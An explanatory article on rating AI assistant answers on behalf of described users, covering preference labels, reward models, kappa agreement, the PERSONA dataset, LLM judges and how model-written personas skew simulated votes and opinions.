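# Rating AI assistant responses as a described user: personas given to human and language-model raters

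## What a rater is asked to do when rating as someone else

In persona-conditioned rating, a rater judges an AI assistant's answers on behalf of a particular kind of user. The rater can be a person or a language model, and a language model in this role is called an LLM judge. The rater reads a short description of the user, called a persona (a novice, a nurse, a retired man in Ohio), and then says which of two answers that user would want, or how good a single answer would be for them. Some personas describe a real person. Synthetic personas don't, and researchers assemble them from statistics, have a language model write them, or do both.

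People use stand-in raters because users want different things from an answer, and asking real users is slow, expensive, or sometimes impossible. Whether a stand-in gives the ratings the user would have given has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on the exact instruction.

### From two answers to a preference label

Suppose someone types "How do I fix a leaking tap?" and the assistant has two candidate answers. One is two lines long: isolate the supply, pull the headgear, swap the washer, regrind the seat if it is scored. The other is a step-by-step guide that starts with where to find the valve that shuts off the water, includes putting the plug in so that no screw goes down the drain, and gets to replacing the washer fourteen steps later. Both are correct. A plumber in the middle of a job would probably want the short answer, and a first-time tenant who has never owned a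 wrench the step-by-step one.

A rater reads the question and both answers and picks one. That choice is a preference label. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used such labels to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two responses matches the odds that a labeler prefers one of them:

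P(labeler prefers B to A) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. Researchers also use preference labels to compare finished assistants by win rate, which is how often raters prefer one assistant's answers to another's.

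That formula doesn't depend on who asked. If 70% of the labels on the tap question favor the step-by-step answer, the gap in reward settles near ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and training nudges the assistant toward fourteen steps for everyone, including plumbers. If the labels split evenly, the gap is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the pair, even though every plumber and tenant may have had a firm view. Ouyang and colleagues raise the option of training models that developers can condition on the preferences of particular groups. They add that someone then has to decide which groups, and that groups need a way to opt out of processes that may harm them.

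An earlier problem is that the labeler did not ask the question. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt and to skip prompts that were too unclear, and they concede that a labeler's reading could differ from what the user meant. Labelers also could not see where a response would end up. For the tap question, they would have only seven words. They would not know that the tenant rents the flat, has no toolbox, and has a landlord who would have sent someone for free. The best answer for her may be a third one that tells her to phone him.

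Hiring experts helps with a different problem, which is judging which answer is right. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required raters of science questions to have a relevant degree and raters of code to have work experience in software. The prompts came from collections of other people's chats. Expert raters may not notice that "headgear" means nothing to a tenant, and long practice in a trade may make it harder to notice.

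### Preferring, role-playing and estimating

Raters in this literature get one of three instructions, and papers do not always make it obvious which.

The simplest instruction is to say which response you yourself prefer. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) saw a query with two responses and rated which one they would prefer to receive, on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) call evaluation "first-person" when the rater is the user for whom the response is meant, and "third-person" when outside annotators work from a description of that user.

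Raters asked for their own preference may still not be giving a first-person rating in the full sense, because the question may be someone else's. A homeowner whose tap works can say which answer about fixing a leak she prefers, but she has no leak to fix. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents the Community Alignment dataset of ratings, shows why researchers accept this. Its annotators rated responses to prompts they had written themselves, which covered real uses better, but a question that matters to one user usually has only one rater. They also rated responses to prompts from a fixed list, because researchers can see how far people disagree about the same thing only when those people share a prompt.

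Another instruction is to answer as the described person, which produces a role-played rating. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated conversations they had just held, and outside annotators then rated the same conversations with instructions to judge "as if they were the users". For the tap, the instruction would be "You are a first-time tenant with no tools. Which answer do you choose?"

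Asking which response better serves a persona is different from asking which one the persona would prefer, because people can prefer a response that serves them worse. The six annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) read a persona, a coding prompt and two responses, and judged which response better served that persona, with correctness explicitly set aside. The tenant may pick the two-line answer because it looks quick, then flood the kitchen. If a rater anticipates this and marks the long answer as better, a check against the tenant's actual choice would count that rating as an error, even though the rater judged her interests well.

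The remaining instruction is to make a perspective-taking estimate, such as how many of 100 first-time tenants would choose the terse answer, or what their average rating would be. The rater does not pretend to be anyone and can answer "about 15", which a role-player cannot. Role-played ratings and perspective-taking estimates are both third-person ratings, but they are different tasks, and success at one is only weak evidence of success at the other.

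### What the description can carry

Some personas state facts about a person's knowledge or circumstances, such as that she has never changed a washer, that she rents, or that the shops are shut. A rater can reason from such facts to a rating, because a person who does not know what a washer is cannot follow an instruction to swap one.

Other personas state tastes, such as a liking for short answers. A stated taste can come so close to naming the winner that the rater has little left to infer. The same is true of personas that are mostly grading criteria. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives its LLM judge a persona called "Factual & Technical Specialist", which consists of instructions to weigh factual correctness and precision, with almost no description of a person. A judge that follows these instructions is usefully applying a criterion, but this is poor evidence that it can predict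 what technical specialists choose. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no evidence on how well language models playing specialists match human specialists at giving preferences.

A persona may also give group membership, such as age, gender, race, education or country. The rater can only make a statistical guess from this, and the guess is only as reliable as the link between the group and the question. Dong and colleagues point out that knowing someone is a doctor does little to predict their favorite drinks, a gap they call persona sparsity. A rater who fills the gap with expectations about the group may stereotype its members or give them all the same view. "First-time tenant" also looks like a group label, but it is useful mostly for the facts it implies about the person's tools and experience.

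### One choice, an average or a spread

A rating given on someone's behalf also needs a target to match. The target may be one person's choice, the average rating that members of a group would give (the group mean), or the share of the group at each point of the scale (the group distribution).

Let 100 plumbers and 100 first-time tenants rate the step-by-step answer from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent), with these invented results:

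| Number giving each rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbers | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.0 |
| First-time tenants | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 3.0 |

The plumbers and tenants have the same mean rating, but the plumbers are mostly lukewarm, while the tenants are split between those who fixed the tap and those who wanted to be told to ring the landlord. A rater who answers "3" for every tenant matches the group mean but gets every tenant's rating wrong. A rater who always answers "5" gets 40 tenants right but misses the mean by two points. So a paper that reports success on group means has not shown that its rater can predict any individual's rating.

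A distribution of answers is the hardest target, and a single role-played answer cannot supply one. Researchers can ask a rater directly what share of people would give each answer, or they can collect many role-played answers and count them. If they count, they have to choose which personas to include and how much weight to give each. *Judging with Confidence*, which aims at distributions of preferences, gives its "Everyday User" persona four times the weight of the others. Until someone compares the resulting distribution with a real population, it reflects the researchers' choice of personas and weights.

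### Accuracy, chance and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rater's choice matches the target. With two answers on offer, a coin scores 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfection. Cohen's kappa puts this on a standard footing:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each party picks each answer. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of answers for the tenant, and each of them chooses the step-by-step answer half the time. Two unconnected choosers with those habits would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. If the rater in fact matches the tenant on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

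The chance term matters more when one answer is popular. Suppose the tenant and the rater each choose the step-by-step answer 90 times out of 100. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11. These totals are possible only if both chose step-by-step 80 times and the rater missed all ten occasions when the tenant wanted the terse answer, so the rater knew only that tenants like step-by-step answers.

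Neither number means much without knowing whose agreement it measures. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, in a weighted version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. This measures agreement among raters, after the researchers had kept only the three ratings per item that agreed best and discarded items on which even those three were far apart. The people who wrote the prompts were not involved, so the raters could agree this closely and still all be wrong about the tenant.

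The same question applies to *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which compared LLM judges with crowdworkers. Its pool of LLM judges matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, against 66% for a held-out crowdworker. This is good evidence that the models could replace those crowdworkers. But the researchers had picked 16 workers out of 34 for agreeing with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time, so the majority vote was already tilted toward the researchers' preferences. OpenAI likewise chose its InstructGPT labelers partly for their agreement with researchers, and those labelers still agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

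The natural standard for a persona rating is the user's own first-person rating, but users don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pair a second time chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If each choice is an independent draw in which the user follows their underlying leaning with probability p, they repeat themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A rater who knew every leaning perfectly would then match about 80% of the recorded choices. The sample is small and the model is crude, but a score of 75% against first-person ratings may be a lot better than it looks.

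### Where the practice came from

Software designers were standing in for users long before anyone rated a chatbot. Alan Cooper, a software designer, dates his first, primitive persona to 1983, when he was writing a project-management program. In Boxes and Arrows' *Personas and the Role of Design Documentation*, he recalls walking a golf course while his code compiled, pretending to be a project manager loosely based on a woman named Kathy and asking his program for features. In *The Origin of Personas*, he describes interviewing users for a later product, finding that they fell into three groups with different goals, tasks and skill levels, and inventing Chuck, Cynthia and Rob to represent them. These personas guided design decisions, but their opinions weren't treated as data. OpenAI's labelers did a similar but less detailed exercise in the final evaluations of InstructGPT. For borderline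 cases, their instructions suggested considering "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task. This asks labelers to imagine being the customer but doesn't describe the customer, so they rely on their own tastes and knowledge.

Language models took over some of the rating soon afterwards. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used a model's feedback in training, and in 2023 Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators to imitate a pool of crowdworkers at a fraction of the cost. The annotators differed in their underlying model, prompt format and worked examples, but none had a persona. For training runs, the researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They added this variation because labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were far more uniform than people's and hid a failure that appears with human labels, where too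 much optimization makes the assistant worse. Later that year Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, had GPT-4 choose responses under a stated preference, such as for one an elementary school student could easily understand or one only a PhD student in the field could. They combined six such preferences into eight simulated users and compared several ways of training an assistant to suit them. GPT-4 ranked one method first, with an average win rate of 55%, while 24 crowdworkers ranked a different one first, with 59%. The eight users existed only as combinations of instructions, so they had no ratings of their own to show whether GPT-4 or the crowdworkers came closer.

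## PERSONA: a preference dataset from 1,586 invented users

Jang and colleagues defined their eight simulated users only by stated preferences. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) introduced 1,586 simulated users with ages, jobs, incomes, religions and hobbies. PRISM, a dataset from the same year, contains about 1,500 people's ratings of the answers language models gave them in conversation, but researchers can't call those people back to rate every new model's answers. *PERSONA* uses synthetic personas because a language model playing one can rate any answer at any time.

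### From a census record to a persona

Castricato and colleagues started from the American Community Survey, whose public microdata contain individual respondents' answers. A persona needs a plausible combination of attributes, but ordinary census tables mostly count people by one attribute at a time, such as age or birthplace. They contain much less about combinations, such as how many Americans over 70 were born in the Philippines. The researchers sampled attributes from the microdata, assembled them into profiles and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, such as a child with a six-figure salary. This filter removed about 8.5% of the combinations.

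The researchers next drew each persona's levels of five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a standard questionnaire. They took quirks, mannerisms and core values from a list they had compiled by hand, and GPT-4 then wrote the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. There are 33 attributes in all. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager who was born in the Philippines, has an income of $178,900 and votes Democrat. She has extremely high openness, low conscientiousness, a green thumb and a habit of gesturing while she talks. Another persona is a ten-year-old who hums while concentrating and whose political views are listed as "Too young to have political views".

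The personas' demographics closely match the US census. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 persona studies, found that only 35% explicitly discuss representativeness, so this match reflects more care than usual. But the American Community Survey doesn't ask about religion or politics, so those attributes, which probably matter a good deal on a controversial question, came from the later steps. A match on age and income is no evidence that the retiree's politics fit her other attributes, let alone that anyone like her would choose the answers the dataset assigns to her.

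The researchers took their questions from PRISM's 8,011 prompts. They dropped any that had no question mark or fewer than five words, and had GPT-4 discard those unlikely to divide opinion. That left 3,868, of which they set aside 868 for testing. They paired personas with prompts at random. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so a model could learn to guess someone's opinions from the topic alone, and random pairing prevents this. But it also means that the ten-year-old may get a question about monetary policy, and GPT-4 has to write the answer she would like. For half of the questions in *WikiPersonas*, a similar dataset about 50 famous people, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4 write things that each celebrity might ask.

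PERSONA has 200 prompts for each of its 1,586 personas and one pair of answers per prompt, for a total of 317,200 preference pairs. Half are for training and half for testing.

### Labels made by rewriting

GPT-4 first answered the prompt without seeing the persona, and Castricato and colleagues treat this answer as the one for a "representative" user. GPT-4 then received the persona and its own answer, and was told to take that person's point of view and work out what would and wouldn't appeal to them. Finally, it rewrote the answer to suit the persona without explicitly mentioning the persona's attributes. The dataset records the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected, although no human or model chose between them.

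Suppose the question is whether cities should ban cars from their centers, and the default answer covers the arguments on each side. For the retired gardener, GPT-4 might rewrite it to emphasize parks and clean air, and the label would record that she prefers the new version. A real woman who fits her description may drive to the garden center every week and dislike that answer.

Under this procedure, the default answer always loses, so a model trained on the pairs can do fairly well by learning to tell rewritten text from default text, regardless of the user. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model write varied candidate answers with no information about the user. GPT-4 then picked a winner while judging as each celebrity, so when several celebrities shared a question, the same answer could win for one and lose for another.

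Another problem is that the prompts in the appendix to *PERSONA* favor short answers for every persona. The critique prompt always says "The demographic prefers short answers." The rewriting prompt tells GPT-4 to use fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the original did, and adds "If you make it longer you are a BAD CHATGPT." If GPT-4 followed these instructions, a rule that always picks the shorter answer would match nearly every label without using the persona. A model trained on this dataset could then become more accurate just by learning to prefer short answers, so it would help to compare its accuracy with that rule's before crediting the personas.

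Castricato and colleagues tested the assumption that the persona prefers the rewrite by having GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the two answers. It chose the rewrite 96% of the time. This check is nearly circular because the same model guessed what the retiree would like, wrote an answer to fit the guess, and then judged that she would like it. If GPT-4 wrongly assumes that gardeners want to hear about gardens, the error affects both the rewrite and the verdict, so it doesn't lower the score.

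The check is partly circular, but it could have failed. The rewriting prompt asks for subtle changes, and if they had been too subtle to notice, GPT-4 would have picked the rewrite about half the time. It picked the rewrite 96% of the time, so it could detect a difference, which may have been the fit to the persona, the length, or both.

### Eighty people in the same role

To get a check that didn't rely on GPT-4, the researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They assigned four participants to each of 20 personas, and each participant saw only one. They told participants that the person described "may or may not actually exist" and instructed them to adopt that person's mindset, pick the answer that person would prefer regardless of their own opinion, and explain each choice in writing. Each participant judged answers to ten questions. For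 each persona, the researchers took the majority view of three participants and kept the fourth as a spare.

GPT-4's choices mostly agreed with the human ones at a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8. If each answer wins about half the time, that means they matched on 80% to 90% of the questions. If each kappa covers one persona's ten questions, the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 is one question.

PERSONA is inconsistent about which model agreed best with people. One paragraph singles out GPT-4 for its high agreement, but the next says that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed more than GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B did. A figure caption then lists Llama 3 both among the models with the most agreement and among those with a wide spread and relatively low accuracy. These inconsistencies make it hard to conclude more than that several models and a group of crowdworkers usually picked the same answer when given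 the same persona. The persona count is also inconsistent, since the conclusion gives 1,000 for training and 568 for testing, which makes 1,568 rather than 1,586.

Castricato and colleagues also tested how much each attribute contributes. For each one, they built 40 small personas from three other attributes, made a copy of each with the attribute added, and compared how the two versions rated answers to 20 questions. A low kappa between the versions means that adding the attribute changed many choices. No single attribute overpowered the rest. This is mildly reassuring, since a dataset in which race or party decided every choice would represent people poorly. But the test measures only how much the choices change. If adding "veteran" changes many ratings, kappa doesn't show whether the model has picked up something true about veterans or is stereotyping them.

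### Two role-players can agree and both be wrong

The main objection to the human check is that the crowdworkers and GPT-4 were both role-playing when they gave their ratings. Nobody could give a first-person rating, because the users are invented.

High agreement in this setup shows that the raters read the description the same way. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a crowdworker and GPT-4 have much the same expectations about what a wealthy retired Democrat who gardens will like. They will agree just as well whether those expectations are accurate or are stereotypes that are wrong about real people of that kind.

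The pairs also made agreement easy because, as in the dataset itself, one answer in each had been rewritten to suit the persona. Spotting the tailored answer is simpler than predicting which of two ordinary answers someone would choose.

Sometimes raters read a persona the same way partly because of their instructions. To check their labels, Tang and colleagues asked nine friends to predict which answers five celebrities, including Donald Trump and Halle Berry, would prefer. The friends had to pass a short quiz about their celebrity or read up first. The instructions told them to assume that people like responses which support their own views, and not to "overthink" whether someone might want to understand the other side. That assumption is debatable, since a politician preparing for a debate might well want the other side's best arguments. The friends matched GPT-4 on 78% of choices, with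 a kappa of about 0.5, and agreed with one another about equally well. These figures don't measure agreement with the celebrities' own choices, and Tang and colleagues suggest getting labels from the celebrities as future work.

Castricato and colleagues concede in their limitations that the feedback may not perfectly mimic real preferences, but they also write that they validated the "fidelity" of the personas with "a real user study". The 80 people in that study were not the users described in the personas, who are invented.

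The human check is still useful. Low agreement would have meant that GPT-4 was ignoring the personas or reading them in ways that people find strange, and passing the check rules that out, at least for these 20 personas. But testing GPT-4's accuracy requires ratings from actual users. Tang and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe GPT-4 as less reliable when it stands in for the user than when it acts as an outside annotator.

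### When consistent preferences are enough

A good reply to this objection is that a test bed doesn't need faithful users. Tang and colleagues make this point in a footnote. They don't claim that a language model can represent famous people faithfully, but they expect the resulting personas to be consistent.

A researcher comparing how quickly two training methods learn a user's taste from 100 examples needs users who differ from one another, would judge the same answers the same way tomorrow, and are available to both methods. For this comparison, it doesn't matter whether anyone like them exists. Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 both to generate the data and to evaluate models, partly so that every method would be tested against the preferences that produced the training data. Synthetic personas are also useful for testing an assistant that asks questions to find out what a user likes,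 because the researcher can check what it learned against the persona's description.

In PERSONA Bench, the benchmark that comes with the dataset, a model answers a question and an LLM judge given a user's persona decides whether the answer still needs revision to suit that user. Models that didn't receive the persona passed about 5% of the time, almost regardless of size. Models did best when they received the persona and first summarized the parts relevant to the question. These results are useful as evidence of how models use information in a prompt, whether or not real people who fit the personas would like the answers.

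A persona can be consistent without matching the real person's current preferences. *WikiPersonas* includes Ellen DeGeneres as a vegan, but notes that she has since given up the diet. Her persona can still be used to test whether an algorithm can learn a dietary preference from examples, because it consistently rejects recipes with meat. However, it is out of date as a guide to what DeGeneres likes to eat, and no test of its consistency would reveal this.

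Consistent preferences are therefore not enough to support any claim about people, such as that an assistant suits older Americans, that users would prefer one product to another, or that a certain share of the public would object to an answer. Training a deployed assistant on such labels is riskier still, because real users then get answers based on GPT-4's predictions and the persona writers' assumptions about them.

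Using PERSONA to compare methods is easier to justify, but it also has problems. The preferences need to be consistent and to depend on the persona, and the instruction to shorten every rewrite undermines the second requirement. If the shorter answer wins for all 1,586 personas, a method can score well without telling any of them apart. Invented users may also be too consistent. Real people often reverse their own choices, and Dubois and colleagues found that overly uniform labels can hide a failure in training. A ranking of methods on PERSONA may change when the labels come from real people, so it needs to be checked against human ratings before anyone relies on it.

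### The same kind of check in 2026

More recent studies have better models and sometimes better descriptions, but they often validate their judges in the same way. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) object that synthetic personas lean on stereotypes, and instead build profiles from people's posts on the social network Bluesky. To test whether these profiles improve a model's answers, they use the requests for advice, creative ideas and leisure from URS Bench, an existing set of user queries. An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues also give the judge a user profile, which the original protocol did not.

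The profile describes a real person who did not write the query and never saw the answers. To validate the judge, nine computer science graduate students read the same queries and profiles and made 419 judgments about which answer was "more personalized and useful". The judge matched their majority choice about 90% of the time. A second LLM judge from another model family ranked the models in nearly the same order.

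*From Feelings to Metrics* studies "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the answers by feel. Its pipeline imitates this by rewriting standard coding problems as a described user might phrase them. LLM judges then compare two models' answers on that user's behalf. For a beginner persona, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time on the original problems and 77% of the time on the personalized versions.

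Six graduate students then judged 32 of these comparisons, 24 with original prompts and eight with personalized ones. Their results appear below with those of the other checks.

| Study | People who role-played | Agreement with the LLM judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues | 80 crowdworkers | not given as a percentage | mostly 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tang and colleagues | 9 friends of the authors | 78% | about 0.5 |
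| Li and colleagues | 9 graduate students | 90% | 0.80 |
| *From Feelings to Metrics*, original prompts | 6 graduate students | 89% | 0.78 |
| *From Feelings to Metrics*, personalized prompts | the same 6 | 50% | −0.06 |

The 90% for URS Bench needs the same caution as PERSONA's kappa, partly because of how the question is worded. Students asked which answer is more personalized will look for signs of the profile, and so will an LLM judge instructed to assess personalization. Users may like those signs less. One of Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models framed an answer about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie* and the anime *Tamako Market*, and they list this answer as an error even though it is personalized.

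In the vibe-testing study, agreement on the original prompts was high partly because the personas state their preferences outright. The advanced developer "prefers concise, technical, high-signal responses", and the novice values detailed explanations. Raters agreed most closely about tone and style. The researchers had also kept only items on which at least two of three LLM judges already agreed, and had left out very long answers.

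On the personalized prompts, the LLM judges always agreed with one another, while the students matched the judges on half the items and each other on only 40%. The paper calls this inconclusive, and eight items are too few to settle the question. The filtering also partly explains the judges' perfect agreement. The students found the work exhausting and admitted to skimming long answers. They also had trouble telling whether an answer met a technical request that they didn't share or fully understand, which is a general problem when one person rates for another. The study's main finding, the swing from 3% to 77%, comes from these personalized prompts, and so far human ratings don't support the LLM judges on them, even when the humans are also role-playing.

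A smaller test in the same study suggests that results can depend heavily on who wrote the description. For the invented advanced developer, GPT-5.1 won 91% of comparisons on the original prompts. For a profile derived from the public material of *Fireship*, a YouTube channel about advanced coding, it won 28% on a set of 25 problems. This is probably because the channel explains things simply for its audience, so its profile combines expertise with a taste for tutorials, a combination the invented expert lacked. GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons for an invented beginner and 4% for a beginner derived from Reddit posts. Only two profiles were derived from real people's material, and neither the YouTuber nor the Reddit user rated any answers.

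## Persona descriptions written by language models, tested against real populations

Researchers can test a set of personas by simulating how thousands of invented Americans would vote and comparing the result with a real election. The comparison can show whether the set as a whole leans in some direction, but not whether any one persona is right. If GPT-4 invents a retiree, for example, there is no real person to ask whether it guessed her tastes correctly. Checking for an overall lean matters because language models now write most of the text in many personas.

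### Starting from web pages, census figures or rejected answers

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas that Tencent AI Lab drew from web data. According to The Decoder, the researchers inferred some personas from pieces of web text and invented others who had some relationship to a persona already in the collection. For example, a page about pruning apple trees might yield an orchard owner, and the orchard owner might yield a seasonal picker who never writes about apples.

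Ge and colleagues wanted varied personas because a model writes different questions as an orchard picker than as an orchard owner. They point out that their billion personas equal about 13% of the world's population, but this compares only the sizes. The number of orchard owners in the collection depends on what people put on the web, and may have little to do with how many there are in the world.

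NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes a four-stage process for creating personas from population statistics. First, a program draws scores for the Big Five personality traits from a bell curve and turns each score into a phrase, such as "Exceptionally organized". A statistical model built on census tables and similar records then supplies age, education, marital status, occupation and location in realistic combinations. Next, a language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Finally, the language model turns all of this into nine descriptions of the same person, including ones about money, health and food.

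NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) announced 6 million American personas. The dataset card, *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), shows that these 6 million descriptions come from 1 million records, so there are fewer invented people than personas. NVIDIA uses the personas mainly to vary its training data. For example, it gives one to a model that plays the user while another model practices using tools.

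In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) give a language model a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model describes in a sentence someone who would prefer the rejected one. In one of their examples, most users prefer a direct answer about taking brownies to a cake sale, but the rejected answer also explains how to package them. The model might then describe a practical person who cares about logistics.

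To test these personas, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-4o read each one and choose between the two answers. With personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o chose the intended answer 91% of the time. As with PERSONA's rewrites, this test is easy to pass, because Llama wrote each persona to explain the intended choice. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth, since several personas can explain the same choice. Someone who prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" as a dinner suggestion may be a vegetarian, or may just like short answers or enthusiasm. Three PhD students found the personas for chosen and rejected answers similarly plausible, but expected those for rejected answers to fit slightly fewer users. Their estimates are the only evidence of how many users the personas fit.

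### Every state votes Democratic

The most direct test of how model-written detail affects a set of personas comes from *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The researchers sampled 1,000 people per state from census data that preserve the combinations of age, sex, race and state. They then had six open models add increasing amounts of detail, which produced about a million personas in total. The paper's running example is a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas:

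| Persona type | What it contains | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Census attributes only | 32, female, Hispanic, Texas |
| Objective | Adds measurable facts that a model fills in | Financial analyst, employed full-time, speaks Spanish at home |
| Subjective | Adds personality, habits and politics that a model fills in | Corrects people's grammar, moderate, independent |
| Descriptive | A free-form life story that a model writes around the census attributes | "Elena Moreno", raised in a Mexican-American household with a strong connection to her heritage |

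A language model then read one persona at a time with a multiple-choice question and picked the answer that suited the persona best. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted for them in the 2024 presidential election, the census-only personas came closest to the real result. The more the model had written, the further the vote moved toward the Democrats. In the most extreme case, every state voted Democratic, whereas Donald Trump actually won 31 of the 50. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had presumably seen those results in training. Prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

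The researchers scored each simulation with this formula:

alignment = 1 − W(p̂, p)

Here p is the real distribution of votes, p̂ is the simulated one, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. With two candidates, W is the gap in support for either one. If 40% of a state's voters chose the Democrat and 75% of its personas did, the score would be 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The researchers also had each model vote as personas that the other models had written, and the bias persisted, so it probably isn't caused by a model reading its own text.

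Some of the error must come from the voting model, since even with a census-only persona it has to guess how a 32-year-old Hispanic Texan votes. But all four persona types use the same voting model, so the extra error comes from the added text and how the model responds to it. The experiment doesn't show whether the problem is detail in general or detail that a model made up. Testing this would require personas with a similar amount of true detail about real voters.

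The researchers also asked 20 questions about climate, shopping, education, entertainment and technology. As the personas gained model-written detail, they increasingly preferred a $35,000 car with low emissions to a $25,000 car with higher ones, liberal arts degrees to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no real answers to compare these with, so the results show only the direction in which the personas' answers shifted. To compare the personas with real opinions, they used 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions and answers on topics from guns to biomedical research. How closely the answers matched the public's again depended on the type of persona, much more on some topics than others.

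Votes and polls are indirect evidence about ratings of assistant responses. None of these personas chose between two answers from an assistant, and a lean toward the Democrats may not matter for practical questions, such as how to fix a tap. It is a bigger concern for PERSONA, which kept the prompts most likely to divide opinion. The researchers followed PERSONA's method when they had models fill in the objective and subjective attributes, so their results are a reason to doubt its personas' politics, though they don't show how many of its preference labels are wrong.

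### How the right people get the wrong opinions

A set of personas can match the census exactly and still give the wrong answer to an opinion question. The share of a population that chooses answer A is

P(A) = Σ P(g) × P(A | g)

where P(g) is the size of group g and P(A | g) is the share of that group choosing A. The census provides the group sizes, but when a language model writes the details that decide the answer, it effectively provides P(A | g). Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 60% of one and 30% of the other would choose A, which makes 45% overall. If the model writes personas that choose A 90% and 80% of the time, the total is 85%, although both groups are exactly the right size.

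One source of error is a model's tendency to write what is likely. If 60% of women like Elena rent their homes and the model gives each of them the most likely housing, it describes them all as renters. Each description is reasonable, but together they include no homeowners. This error, called flattening, happens before anyone asks the persona to rate anything.

Models also tend to write pleasant people. The researchers found that the tone of their personas became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more. In the life stories for Florida, "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent, while words about hardship were absent. The researchers think this cheerfulness helps explain the skewed answers. That's plausible, but a direct test would be to add some debts and illnesses to the same personas and see whether their votes change.

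Unrealistic combinations of traits can also come from a statistical model rather than a language model. NVIDIA acknowledges that its statistical model treats occupation as independent of zip code once education, age and sex are known. Under that assumption, a man of a given age and education is as likely to be a commercial fisherman in Nebraska as on the coast of Alaska. The model can therefore produce the right total number of fishermen but place many of them far from the sea.

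Other researchers argue that more detail helps. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), whose subtitle calls a more detailed and realistic profile "all you need", also starts from census data and has a language model enrich the profiles. *DeepPersona* (2025) reports that its detailed "national citizens" deviated 17% less from real Big Five data than citizens simulated by a language model did. This finding doesn't contradict the election results, because a detailed persona can improve on another simulated citizen and still do worse than a bare census record. Personality scores may also be easier to get right than votes.

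### Whom the personas are supposed to represent

Many persona studies lack a target population as clear as the election study's, which was the voters of each state. *Whose Personae?* reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers from leading AI and language-technology venues, all published between January 2023 and April 2025 with "persona" in the title or abstract. Two researchers coded each paper. They found that 27 papers (43%) were about an undifferentiated "general population", while others were about users of a particular platform (25%), people in an occupation (8%) or healthcare populations (5%). About half of the papers mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text.

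Of the 63 papers, 22 (35%) discussed representativeness. This mattered less for some of the other 41, since 11% of the sample involved simulations or fictional characters, and fictional characters have no real population to represent. But researchers who claim to personalize an assistant for people in general need to say which people they mean. The interaction was also artificial in 60% of the papers. For example, researchers would tell a model to suppose that someone is politically liberal and opposes military expansion, but users don't usually describe themselves that way.

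The review ends with a checklist for persona studies, which covers:

- the task and its intended use
- the population, its attributes and the format of the personas
- the source of the data and how the personas were made
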